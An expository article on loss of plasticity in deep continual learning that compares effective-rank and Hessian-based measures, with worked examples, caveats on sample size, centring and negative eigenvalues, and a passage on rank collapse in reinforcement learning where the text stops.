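# Effective rank and Hessian-based measures of plasticity loss in deep networks, and what limits their computation

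## What loss of plasticity is and how it is measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes them step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. In most applications, engineers train a network once and then freeze its weights. In continual learning, training continues through a sequence of tasks, and the network starts each task with the weights it had at the end of the previous one. Plasticity is the network's ability to keep learning under these conditions. Loss of plasticity is the gradual decline of that ability. After enough tasks, the network learns new material more slowly or less well than it did before, even though its architecture and learning algorithm have not changed.

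Loss of plasticity is distinct from catastrophic forgetting, the better-known problem in continual learning, in which training on new data ruins performance on old data. Researchers detect forgetting by retesting the network on earlier tasks, and loss of plasticity by looking at how it learns the newest one. Either can occur without the other. Re-randomising a network's weights before every task erases everything it has learned but keeps it fully plastic, while freezing the weights prevents both forgetting and learning.

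Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave the most systematic demonstration of plasticity loss. They trained one image classifier on thousands of two-class problems in a row. On early problems it classified up to 88% of unseen images correctly, but by the 2,000th its accuracy had fallen to about that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and at some settings below it. The preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), traces the first hints of the effect to psychologists in the early 2000s, whose small networks learned late-added examples less well than the original ones, even after the same number of passes. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, also found it in GPT-style language models with 5 million to 314 million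 parameters, excluding embeddings. The larger models took longer to lose plasticity.

### The test problems

Most of the evidence on rank and plasticity comes from a handful of artificial task sequences. Two of them use MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In Permuted MNIST, each task applies one random rearrangement of the pixels to every image and keeps the labels. Random Label MNIST keeps the images but gives each one a random digit as its label, redrawn for every task, so the network can only memorise the labels. The number of images and training passes varies widely between studies, even for the same benchmark. For Random Label MNIST, *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) used 1,200 images and 400 passes per task, whereas *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss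 of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) used 51,200 images and 200 passes. Dohare's version of Permuted MNIST shows each image once.

Continual ImageNet is the sequence of two-class problems just described. Each task uses two classes of photographs from ImageNet, with 1,200 images for training and 200 for testing, all shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Dohare and colleagues reset the weights leading into the two output units to zero at every change of task. They concede that this is not ideal for studying plasticity, because it gives the learning system information about when the task changes. Incremental CIFAR starts with five classes from the CIFAR-100 image collection and adds five more at each stage until all 100 are present. An 18-layer residual network trains on the old classes as well as the new ones, which removes forgetting as a factor.

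Slowly-Changing Regression is small enough to run in 15 minutes on one processor core. The input is a string of bits. Some are random, and the rest stay fixed except that one of them flips after every *T* examples. A network with 100 hidden units and random weights generates the target values. The learner has only five hidden units, so it can never match the target everywhere and must keep adjusting its approximation. In Slippery Ant, a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards rather than labelled examples, controls the eight joints of a simulated ant. The agent earns reward when the ant moves forward, and the friction between the ant's feet and the floor changes every 2 million time steps.

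Most of these problems switch tasks abruptly, which may exaggerate the loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports, from four benchmarks, that the loss depends heavily on how sudden the transitions are and that networks stay plastic longer when tasks blend into one another. But plasticity can also decline without abrupt switches, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found when they trained on an unchanging mixture of languages.

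### Competing scores

Plasticity loss has no agreed definition, as Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One common measure is the error at the end of each task. Lewandowski and colleagues write *J*ₖ for the average loss on task *k* when training on it stops, and say plasticity is lost when *J*ₖ rises with *k*. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, instead call a network plastic if it brings the loss below a set tolerance on every task within a fixed number of steps.

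Kumar and colleagues instead average accuracy over the whole task. If a task lasts *M* batches and *a*ⱼ is the accuracy on batch *j*, their average online task accuracy is (Σⱼ *a*ⱼ)/*M*. A network that learns quickly reaches high accuracy early in the task, which raises its average.

The two can disagree about the same run. Suppose that every task lasts four passes through the data, and compare the first task with two possible versions of the fiftieth (the numbers are invented):

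| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Average | End of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 40% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Task 50, bad start | 10% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 65% | 90% |
| Task 50, slow climb | 40% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 65% | 90% |

End-of-task accuracy is unchanged after 49 tasks, but average accuracy has fallen by ten points. Lewandowski and colleagues prefer the end-of-task score because weights fitted to the old task give wrong answers when the task switches, as in the middle row, and no learner can avoid that. In an appendix, they show regularised networks whose end-of-task error stays constant while their average online error rises. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) uses the average because it reflects both how well and how fast a network fits its data, which is the concern in the bottom row. Differences in speed can be large in practice.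 On the 5,000th task of Continual ImageNet, Dohare and colleagues found that their continual backpropagation method needed about ten passes to reach its best accuracy, while a freshly initialised network needed about 125, though the final accuracies were close. The two versions of task 50 have the same end-of-task and average scores, so they can be distinguished only by the learning curve within the task.

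Both scores also presuppose tasks of equal difficulty. Incremental CIFAR breaks that condition, because telling 100 classes apart is harder than telling five apart and accuracy would fall in any case. The remedy is to compare with a fresh network. Klein and colleagues build this into their general definition, which in its simplest form is

loss of plasticity = *c*(continued) − *c*(fresh),

where *c* is the loss on the latest task after training on it, starting in one case from the weights left by all the earlier tasks and in the other from random ones. On Incremental CIFAR the continued network did better than the retrained one up to about 40 classes and ended 5% below it at 100.

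Comparing a network with a freshly initialized one can also miss a loss of plasticity. On Permuted MNIST, accuracy first rises over the tasks and then falls steadily. After the peak, the downward trend indicates a loss of plasticity, but the comparison shows none while accuracy remains above its first-task level.

Plasticity can also be tested on a task outside the training sequence. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) save copies of the weights during training, train each copy for 2,000 optimiser steps on randomly generated targets, and compare the result with what the initial weights achieve. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues train their language models on a repeating cycle of eight languages and, after each cycle, train a copy on Vietnamese, a ninth language. They measure the area under the validation loss curve, which accounts for learning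 speed, and compare it with the result for the same model after its first cycle. By this measure, an 83-million-parameter model began to deteriorate only after the seventh cycle, while the two smallest models deteriorated from the first.

A network that loses plasticity may become unable to fit its training data, or it may still fit them but generalise worse to new examples. Random Label MNIST can reveal only the first failure, since random labels leave nothing to generalise, while Continual ImageNet is sensitive to both because it is scored on unseen images. To distinguish the two, some authors call the failure to fit "loss of trainability". Dohare and colleagues attribute the loss they study largely to this failure, and leave open whether a single mechanism causes both.

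### Gradient, Hessian, eigenvalue, singular value

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight: how much the loss changes per unit of change in that weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope, and the step size, or learning rate, sets how far. The Hessian describes how the slopes themselves change. It is a square table with one row and one column per weight, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which slope *i* changes as weight *j* moves. For a small change δ in the weights θ,

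*L*(θ + δ) ≈ *L*(θ) + *g*ᵀδ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ,

with *g* the gradient and *H* the Hessian.

An eigenvector of the Hessian *H* is a direction *v* that the Hessian only rescales, so that *Hv* = λ*v*. The factor λ is its eigenvalue, which is also the curvature of the loss along *v*. Singular values are similar quantities defined for matrices of any shape, including the feature matrix, which has one row per input and one column per unit of a layer. Multiplying every vector of length one by a matrix produces an ellipsoid. The singular values are the lengths of its half-axes, and a singular value of zero means that the matrix flattens some direction completely. For a symmetric matrix such as the Hessian, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

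The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. In practice few singular values are exactly zero, so researchers use an effective rank, which counts only those that are not negligible.

A loss with two parameters shows what a missing direction looks like. Let

*L*(*a*, *b*) = ½(*a* + *b* − 1)².

Both partial derivatives of the loss equal *a* + *b* − 1, and all four entries of the Hessian are 1. The eigenvalue along the direction (1, 1) is 2. Along (1, −1) it is 0, because raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. Gradient descent from *a* = *b* = 0 with step size ½ reaches *a* = *b* = ½ in one step, where the loss is zero. The task is therefore solved perfectly even though half the directions are flat. The flatness would matter if a later task required a change in *a* − *b* while the model's output still depended only on *a* + *b*.

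A direction with zero curvature can still have a nonzero slope. The Hessian of the loss ½*a*² + *b* also has one zero eigenvalue, yet gradient descent can lower this loss indefinitely by reducing *b*.

The largest eigenvalue of a network's Hessian, called the sharpness, gives the curvature in the most curved direction. The Hessian's effective rank is roughly how many directions are curved at all. Lewandowski and colleagues connect this rank with plasticity. They measure it at the first step of a new task, because the Hessian depends on the data as well as the weights and so changes when the task switches, before any weight is updated.

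### The rival indicators and what they are for

Several simpler quantities are alternatives to rank. Dead units output zero for every input, so no gradient flows through them. Dohare and colleagues counted them on 2,000 sample images and found up to 25% of units dead after 800 tasks of Permuted MNIST. Dormant units are usually defined as units with almost no activity, often relative to the rest of their layer, though Prakash and colleagues use the term for units that output a positive value on every input. The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, which tends to grow over long training. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, and the update norm is the length of the step taken. If the update norm fell to zero, the weights would stop changing.

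All these indicators are appealing because they take less compute than a direct test of plasticity, which requires a training run for every set of weights tested. In the language-model experiment, each test used 5 billion tokens of text after every 40 billion of ordinary training, adding an eighth to the total, and the experimenters then discarded the resulting weights. A number computed from a few thousand examples would require far less compute, and it could show that a network needs attention before the next task arrives.

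The usefulness of such a measure depends on how it relates to plasticity. The weakest relation is correlation, where the measure changes as plasticity is lost. In Dohare and colleagues' Permuted MNIST runs, the number of dead units increased, the weights grew larger, and feature rank fell while accuracy declined. They call these three quantities correlates of plasticity loss.

If an indicator explains plasticity loss, changing it should change how well the network learns. Kastner and colleagues tested this by starting networks with *d* singular values of each weight matrix set to 1 and the rest near 0.00001, holding the overall size of the matrices constant, and counting the steps to perfect training accuracy on a subset of MNIST. Networks with fewer large singular values took longer to train. Lewandowski and colleagues use a looser standard, calling an explanation consistent if the indicator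 and the error move together in every setting tried. This standard can rule out bad explanations but cannot show that the remaining indicator is a cause.

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, ask whether an indicator computed before training on a task can predict the k-step gain, the share of the loss that the next *k* steps will remove. An indicator may predict this gain without causing plasticity loss. It may also seem predictive when it is not, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate. *Local Redundancy* (2026) therefore corrects its correlations for the task number when it compares its own proposed predictor with effective rank, the share of dormant units and the weight norm. In large language models, where the search for indicators has only begun, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked weight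 growth, dormant units and collapsed attention heads, and report correlates but no "smoking gun".

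## How effective rank is defined, computed and normalised

The exact rank of a matrix computed from data is almost uninformative, because noise makes nearly all the singular values non-zero. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all 1 has singular values 2 and 0, so its rank is 1. Changing one entry to 1.001 raises the smaller singular value to about 0.0005 and the rank to 2. Rounding errors have the same effect on a smaller scale. The feature matrix of a layer with 500 live units, sampled on 2,000 inputs, will therefore usually have rank 500, whether the units carry 500 different signals or slight variations on ten.

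An *n* × *d* matrix has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_q, where *q* = min(*n*, *d*). Definitions of effective rank differ in which of these values count as negligible. In some, the threshold is relative to the other singular values, so multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change the effective rank. Others use a fixed cut-off.

### Entropy rank

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, came to the problem from signal processing, where engineers often adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. Exact rank jumps between whole numbers, so gradient methods cannot minimise it. Their continuous replacement scales the singular values to sum to one, *p*ₖ = σₖ/Σⱼσⱼ, and treats the results as probabilities:

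entropy rank = exp(−Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ), with 0 ln 0 = 0.

The sum is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when the probabilities are equal. Its exponential is the number of equal probabilities that would give the same entropy.

Roy and Vetterli prove that the entropy rank lies between 1 and the exact rank. It equals 1 only when there is a single non-zero singular value, and it equals the exact rank only when all the non-zero singular values are the same. Transposing the matrix, rotating its rows or columns, or multiplying it by a non-zero constant doesn't change the entropy rank. Rescaling a single column does, although the exact rank stays the same. Doubling one unit's activations and halving its outgoing weights would therefore change a layer's entropy rank without changing the network's output.

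They also prove that the entropy rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their entropy ranks, but only for symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. Covariance matrices meet this condition, but Hessians in general do not.

Their example is a 4 × 4 correlation matrix with one parameter, ρ, and singular values (1 + |ρ|)², 1 − ρ² (twice) and (1 − |ρ|)². The exact rank is 4 whenever −1 < ρ < 1, but the entropy rank falls from 4 at ρ = 0 to 3.08 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.49 at ρ = 0.9.

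A 1960 theorem by L. L. Campbell gives the entropy rank a concrete meaning. It concerns *R* independent random vectors with *M* components each, whose covariance matrix has the given singular values, and all the products formed by taking one component from each vector. Describing these products exactly takes *M*ᴿ coefficients, but an approximation whose error vanishes as *R* grows needs only about *K* of them, and the *R*th root of *K* approaches the entropy rank. Roy and Vetterli therefore interpret the entropy rank as the average number of significant dimensions per vector.

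The formula is undefined for a matrix of zeros, which a layer of dead units produces. Wang and colleagues set the value to 0 in that case.

### Threshold rank and energy rank

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind regenerative regularisation, count singular values until they reach 99% of the total:

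threshold rank = the smallest *k* for which σ₁ + … + σₖ ≥ 0.99 (σ₁ + … + σ_q).

This effective rank is a whole number between 1 and the exact rank. If 512 singular values are all equal, it is 507. Kumar and colleagues often found final values of only 20 to 100 in networks that had 512 units in the last hidden layer and were trained to predict future reward in Atari games.

Energy rank applies the same rule to the squared singular values, σ₁², σ₂² and so on. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, prefer it because it has a standard interpretation, which threshold rank lacks. Energy rank is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance, or the lowest rank at which another matrix can reproduce the features with less than 1% squared error. Strictly, the variance interpretation holds only if each column's mean has been subtracted first.

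Squaring the singular values matters most when the spectrum has a long tail. Suppose one singular value is 1 and 500 others are 0.001. The small values make up a third of the sum, so the threshold rank is 486. They make up only 0.05% of the sum of squares, so the energy rank is 1. The entropy rank is 15. All three are correct, but threshold rank is unsuitable for a researcher who regards the tail as noise.

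### Participation ratio and stable rank

Neuroscientists usually measure dimensionality with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are normally the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix and so correspond to squared singular values. As *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) explains, it runs from 1, when one dimension holds all the variance, to the exact rank, when the dimensions share it equally. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show why it is more robust than exact rank. If *D* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both measures give *D*. One additional tiny eigenvalue raises the exact rank to *D* + 1 but barely moves the participation ratio.

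The participation ratio is also easy to compute because it doesn't require finding the eigenvalues. For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, and the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries. Entropy rank and the 99% counts, however, require the whole spectrum.

Stable rank compares the total with the largest term:

stable rank = (σ₁² + … + σ_q²) / σ₁².

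It also runs from 1 to the exact rank. Computing it takes only the matrix entries and the largest singular value.

These measures belong to one family, which Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, builds from the Rényi entropies,

*H*_α = ln(Σᵢ *p*ᵢ^α) / (1 − α).

When *p*ᵢ is proportional to the *i*-th squared singular value, the exponential of *H*_α is the exact rank at α = 0, the entropy rank of the squared singular values as α approaches 1, the participation ratio at α = 2 and the stable rank as α goes to infinity. A higher α gives more weight to the largest values, so the exponential of *H*_α never increases as α rises.

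Del Giudice recommends the entropy version for general use and the participation ratio as a conservative estimate, but considers the last member of the family too insensitive. That measure gives 2 for both the eigenvalues 2, 2, 0, 0 and the eigenvalues 2, 1, 1, 0, while the entropy version gives 2 and 2.83 respectively.

### Fixed cut-offs

Epsilon-rank is the number of eigenvalues larger than a fixed threshold ε. It ranges from 0 to the size of the matrix. ε is hard to choose, although for a Hessian it can be based on the number of training steps available.

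Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, count the singular values of Φ/√*n* that exceed a fixed cut-off ε, where Φ is the feature matrix and *n* is the number of inputs. Without the division by √*n*, the singular values would grow roughly in proportion to √*n*, so a larger sample would push more of them over the cut-off. The squared singular values of Φ/√*n* are the eigenvalues of a matrix averaged over inputs, which converges as the sample grows. Lyle and colleagues use this to prove that the count also converges, unless ε equals one of the limiting singular values.

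Some researchers studying representation collapse deliberately avoid dividing by the largest singular value. In this failure, all the features shrink towards zero together, so a relative measure would not change.

### A worked example

The table applies each formula to a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, which are also its singular values. The last column shows the result after multiplying every entry of the matrix by 0.01.

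| Measure | Original matrix | Matrix × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 6 | 6 |
| Threshold rank | 6 | 6 |
| Energy rank | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy rank | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Entropy rank of squared values | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Participation ratio of squared values | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Stable rank | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Epsilon-rank, ε = 0.03 | 6 | 3 |
| Lyle's count, ε = 0.01, *n* = 100 | 6 | 1 |

The singular values sum to 32, and the first five sum to only 31, or 96.9% of the total, so the threshold rank is six. Their squares sum to 342, and the first four account for 340 of that, or 99.4%. As shares of their sum, the singular values are ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/32, which gives an entropy of 1.9375 bits and an entropy rank of 2^1.9375, or 3.83. The participation ratio is 342²/69,906 and the stable rank is 342/256. After the rescaling, the largest eigenvalues are 0.16, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, and only the first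 three exceed 0.03.

Whether a measure should change when activations are rescaled depends on how the rescaling affects the network. If a layer's activations shrink a hundredfold and nothing compensates, the gradients of its outgoing weights shrink too, and the number of singular values above a fixed cut-off falls. If the outgoing weights grow a hundredfold at the same time, the network computes the same function as before, but that number still falls.

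PyTorch's rank function treats a singular value as zero if it is below σ₁ × *n* × 0.00000012, where the last factor is the rounding precision of 32-bit numbers. With *n* = 2,000 inputs, the cutoff is about 0.024% of σ₁. Moalla and colleagues classify this rank as an absolute measure, but rescaling does not change it because the cutoff is proportional to σ₁.

Effective rank also depends, less obviously, on whether researchers analyse Φ or ΦᵀΦ. The entries of ΦᵀΦ are inner products between the columns of Φ, and its singular values are the squares of those of Φ. The threshold rank of ΦᵀΦ is therefore the energy rank of Φ, while the energy rank of ΦᵀΦ uses the fourth powers of Φ's singular values. For the singular values in the table, a 99% cutoff gives 6 for the threshold rank of Φ, 4 for its energy rank and 2 for the energy rank of ΦᵀΦ.

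In practice the measures usually move together. Moalla and colleagues tracked five of them (entropy rank, energy rank, threshold rank, Lyle's count and PyTorch's) while training agents on Atari games and simulated robots with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They correlated each pair of curves within each run, and the averages over runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. Entropy rank and energy rank formed one cluster, and Lyle's count and PyTorch's another. Threshold rank grouped with the first cluster in one setting and with the second in the other two. Large, steady declines will probably appear whichever formula is used, but the lower correlations are a reason for caution about small differences between methods. The comparison covers only feature matrices, not Hessians.

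### Conflicting names

Papers use the same few names for different formulas. Roy and Vetterli use "effective rank" to mean entropy rank, as do Dohare and colleagues in their preprint. Kumar and colleagues use it to mean threshold rank, as do Lewandowski and colleagues, who apply it to the Hessian. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses it for the threshold rank of a matrix of inner products between per-example gradients. By the squaring rule, this is the energy rank of the gradients.

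The term "stable rank" is even more confusing. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it for threshold rank in *Plasticine*, a software benchmark for plasticity in reinforcement learning, and list it beside entropy rank, which they call "effective rank". For the spectrum in the table, their "stable rank" is 6, while the standard stable rank is 1.34. The journal version of Dohare and colleagues' paper plots "stable rank" where the preprint plotted effective rank, so it is safer to check the formulas before comparing the two sets of curves. "Feature rank" can mean Lyle's count or, in Moalla and colleagues' work, the energy rank of the same matrix.

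### Normalisation

Dividing a feature rank by the width of the layer expresses it as a share of the layer's units, so Kumar's 20 to 100 out of 512 becomes 4% to 20%. These shares can be compared between layers of different widths, provided that the sample contains many more inputs than the widest layer has units. If the sample has fewer inputs than a layer has units, that layer cannot reach 100%, however varied its features. Bekal, Pujari and Kelly (2025), in *Continual Learning with Query-Only Attention*, normalise the rank of a final-layer Hessian because that rank depends on the size of the network.

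When the matrix is much larger than any sample, it is better to divide the effective rank by the largest rank the sample allows. Lewandowski and colleagues approximate the Hessian with the gradients of *M* examples. The approximation's rank cannot exceed *M*, so it underestimates the number of curved directions. They report the effective rank as a fraction of this maximum and interpret only its decline. This is reasonable for following one network over time, or for comparing training methods on the same architecture, as long as *M* stays fixed.

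Dividing effective rank by its value at initialisation makes every curve start at 1, so it shows which network has lost the larger share of its rank, even when the architectures differ. But the ratio hides the absolute rank, so a layer that falls from 400 to 200 and one that falls from 40 to 20 both end at 0.5. The ratio can also rise above 1, because random weights don't necessarily give the highest rank. The Hessian depends on the data, so its initial effective rank has to be measured on a task comparable with the later ones.

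Normalising does not make effective ranks from different formulas comparable, whichever denominator is used. For the matrix in the table, the threshold rank is 100% of the maximum rank, the energy rank is 67% and the stable rank is 22%.

### Sample size and noise

A small sample lowers the measured rank well before the sample's maximum comes into play. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate law for the participation ratio of *P* inputs and *Q* units drawn from much larger populations:

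1/measured ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/true.

Researchers can observe every unit in an artificial network, so only the inputs are a sample. The law then reduces to 1/measured ≈ 1/*P* + 1/γ, where *P* is the number of inputs sampled and γ is the value the same units would give with unlimited inputs. If γ is 50, a sample of 100 inputs gives about 33 and a sample of 2,000 gives about 49. Dividing by the largest possible rank makes the discrepancy worse. In a layer of 2,000 units, that rank is 100 for the first sample and 2,000 for the second, so the two would score 33% and 2.4%.

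Dohare and colleagues compute entropy rank on 2,000 random examples before each task, in networks with 2,000 units per hidden layer. The law suggests that 2,000 examples are plenty for a γ near 50. For a γ of 1,000, it predicts a measured value of 667. If γ then dropped to 500, the measured value would be 400, so a true fall of 50% would be measured as a fall of 40%. The error is therefore larger when the rank is high, even though the sample size is fixed.

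The law assumes centred data, inputs whose activation vectors have similar lengths, and large values of *P*, *Q* and the true dimension. It concerns the participation ratio, not entropy rank, but simulations by Del Giudice show the same downward bias in both, most severe when the true spectrum is nearly flat. The bias arises because large sample eigenvalues come out too large and small ones too small, which makes the spectrum look more uneven than it is.

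The participation ratio is biased because the usual formula includes terms in which the same input appears more than once. Chun and colleagues correct this by averaging only over distinct inputs. They also offer a version that corrects only for the sampling of inputs, which suits a network whose units are all visible. For entropy rank, Del Giudice recommends using shrinkage methods to pull the sample eigenvalues towards one another before applying the formula.

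Noise in the matrix entries, by contrast, raises the measured effective rank. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures the dimensionality of token representations in transformers, the networks behind language models, after averaging each token's representation over many contexts. The averages contain estimation error, which adds roughly the same small variance in every direction. Suppose a layer has 512 units and its true features vary in only two directions, each with variance 1. If the error adds 0.01 to the variance in all 512 directions, the participation ratio rises from 2 to about 24, because the 510 small eigenvalues together have a large effect even though any one of them alone would barely change the ratio.

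*Through the Looking Glass* compares training runs in which the variance behind this error differed by a factor of 700, so a single constant could not correct for it. It instead splits the contexts into two halves and computes the participation ratio from the covariance between the halves, where independent errors cancel on average. Most plasticity studies do not have this problem when measuring features, because a network with fixed weights always returns the same activations for the same input. The problem arises when the rows are averages or when the network contains deliberate randomness.

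### Centring and the choice of layer

Centring means subtracting each unit's average activation before computing the spectrum. Neuroscientists usually do this, but the feature-rank formulas of Kumar et al., Lyle et al. and Moalla et al. all use the raw matrix. Centring can change the rank a lot because many networks have units that never output negative values, so their average activations are far from zero. If the average activation produces a singular value of 100 and the variation around it produces ten singular values of 1, the raw matrix has an entropy rank of 1.67 and an energy rank of 1. After centring, both ranks are 10.

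Centring the activations, by subtracting their average over inputs, makes the rank count only the directions that distinguish inputs. Little is lost by removing the average, because most output layers have a bias, a constant added to each output, that can supply the average's contribution. A layer that returns the same non-zero activations for every input has a rank of 1 before centring and 0 after it, and 0 better describes its usefulness. The argument against centring is that gradient descent operates on the raw activations, and a dominant average direction affects how it behaves.

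One can also divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation, which is equivalent to using correlations instead of covariances. Del Giudice recommends this when variables have arbitrary or incompatible scales. But in a network it would give a nearly inactive unit as much weight as a highly active one, so it could hide the decline the measure is supposed to detect.

Most studies measure the effective rank of the last hidden layer. The output is a linear function of that layer, so the layer's rank limits which targets the network can fit by changing the output weights alone. Lyle and colleagues note that other work on representations often examines earlier layers. Dohare and colleagues report an average over the network, which can hide a bottleneck in one layer. For example, hidden layers with ranks of 300, 300 and 30 have the same average as three layers with rank 210.

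Reinforcement-learning agents often consist of two networks, one that chooses actions and one that predicts reward, and the two can have different ranks. In the Atari game Phoenix, Moalla and colleagues found that the action network's rank collapsed while the reward network's rank was still high.

### Negative eigenvalues

All the relative formulas assume non-negative values. Singular values and the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are never negative, but a Hessian has negative eigenvalues when the loss curves downwards in some direction.

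The entropy formula for effective rank fails when a Hessian has both positive and negative eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, their sum is 2, so the "probabilities" in the formula are 1.5 and −0.5, and the logarithm of −0.5 is not a real number. If they are 1 and −1, the sum is zero and the probabilities are undefined. Other formulas still return a value, but it can be misleading. The participation ratio of 3 and −1 is (3 − 1)²/(9 + 1) = 0.4, which is less than one dimension, and an epsilon-rank that counts only eigenvalues above ε omits directions of negative curvature, however strong that curvature is.

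Taking absolute values first solves the problem. The shares become ¾ and ¼, and the entropy rank is 1.75. For 1 and −1 the rank is 2, as it should be for two equally curved directions. Lewandowski and colleagues do this implicitly by using the Hessian's singular values instead of its eigenvalues.

Bekal and colleagues use the Hessian's signed eigenvalues in the entropy formula. This should be harmless, apart from rounding errors, for the final-layer block they measure. The output depends linearly on that layer's weights, so the block has no negative eigenvalues under squared error or cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The same formula would fail on a full Hessian, which can have negative eigenvalues.

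Some statistical software, such as Del Giudice's program, replaces a matrix that has negative eigenvalues with the nearest one that has none. That makes sense for a correlation matrix, where a negative eigenvalue can only be an artefact of estimation. In a Hessian, however, negative eigenvalues represent real downward curvature, and removing them would discard directions along which the loss can fall.

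## Why the rank of a network's features is read as its ability to keep learning

The output layer of most networks is linear, so each output is a weighted sum of the features in the last hidden layer. If those features vary in only a few independent directions, the output layer has little to combine for a new task. This is the usual reason for treating a fall in feature rank as a loss of plasticity. The argument is sound for the output layer but weaker for the network as a whole.

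### What the output layer can fit

Let Φ be the feature matrix for *n* inputs, and let *w* be the output-layer weights for one output. The outputs for all *n* inputs are then Φ*w*, a weighted sum of the columns of Φ. The set of all such sums is the column space of Φ, and its dimension is the rank of Φ. Retraining only the output layer changes *w* but not Φ, so the outputs stay in this space. If the targets of a new task lie outside it, some error remains however long training lasts.

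Take a last hidden layer with three units and a task with four inputs:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Unit 3 is the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2. Output weights of 1, 0 and 0 reproduce the old labels exactly. For the new labels, least squares outputs 0 for every input, because these labels are orthogonal to all three columns. No output weights can even get the signs right, because A and D have exactly opposite features and therefore opposite outputs, yet both labels are positive. Adding a bias doesn't help, since it would have to be positive for A and D and negative for B and C. The network fails even though it gives all four inputs different features.

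For larger problems, suppose the targets are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance. The best output weights then account for an average fraction *r*/*n* of the sum of the squared targets, where *r* is the rank of the features and *n* is the number of inputs. With 2,000 inputs and a rank of 100, that is 5%. The features usually fit real labels better than this, because real labels tend to follow patterns in the inputs that the features already pick up.

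Strictly, the argument concerns exact rank, which noise nearly always keeps at its maximum. Effective rank matters because training time is limited. When gradient descent fits *w* by minimising ½‖Φ*w* − *y*‖², each step multiplies the error along the *i*-th singular direction by 1 − ησᵢ², where η is the step size and σᵢ is the singular value. Training is unstable if η exceeds 2/σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value. With η = 1/σ₁², halving the error takes 69 steps in a direction whose singular value is a tenth of the largest, and about 6,900 steps if it is a hundredth. A short task can end before the error in such a weak direction falls much. If the step size is always tuned to σ₁, only the ratio σᵢ/σ₁ matters, which favours relative measures of rank. If the step size stays fixed while the features shrink, their absolute size matters as well.

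### What the earlier layers can do about it

All of this assumes that Φ stays fixed, but ordinary training updates every layer. If training turned unit 3 in the example from the sum of the other two units into their product, its column would become 1, −1, −1, 1, which is the new labelling, so the output layer could fit it perfectly. When the rank is low at the start of a task, then, the output layer cannot solve the task alone, but the network may still learn it by changing Φ.

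Low feature rank implies lost plasticity only if the earlier layers are also hard to change, which depends on why the rank is low. A dead unit passes no gradient back to its incoming weights. Dohare and colleagues point out that in Permuted MNIST, where no pixel value is negative, a first-layer unit that dies stays dead. Training can separate two duplicate units if their outgoing weights differ, because they then generally receive different gradients. If their outgoing weights also match, they get identical updates and remain copies. A layer that has lost half its rank to dead units may therefore be much harder to repair than one that has lost half to duplicates, even though their feature rank is the same.

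Rank also does not show which directions survive. A new task whose labels followed unit 2 would be easy for the rank-two layer above. A classifier with ten classes can classify perfectly with about ten directions, so some loss of rank is expected from successful training. Kumar and colleagues note that rank also falls in supervised learning, where the drop usually helps the network generalise.

### Rank collapse in reinforcement learning

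Kumar and colleagues nonetheless made falling rank a warning sign, in work on agents that learn to predict reward. Such an agent has a value network, which estimates the total future reward for taking a given action in a given situation. The true total is unknown during training, so the target is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate for the next situation, which comes from a slightly older copy of the same network. Training a network on its own estimates is called bootstrapping.

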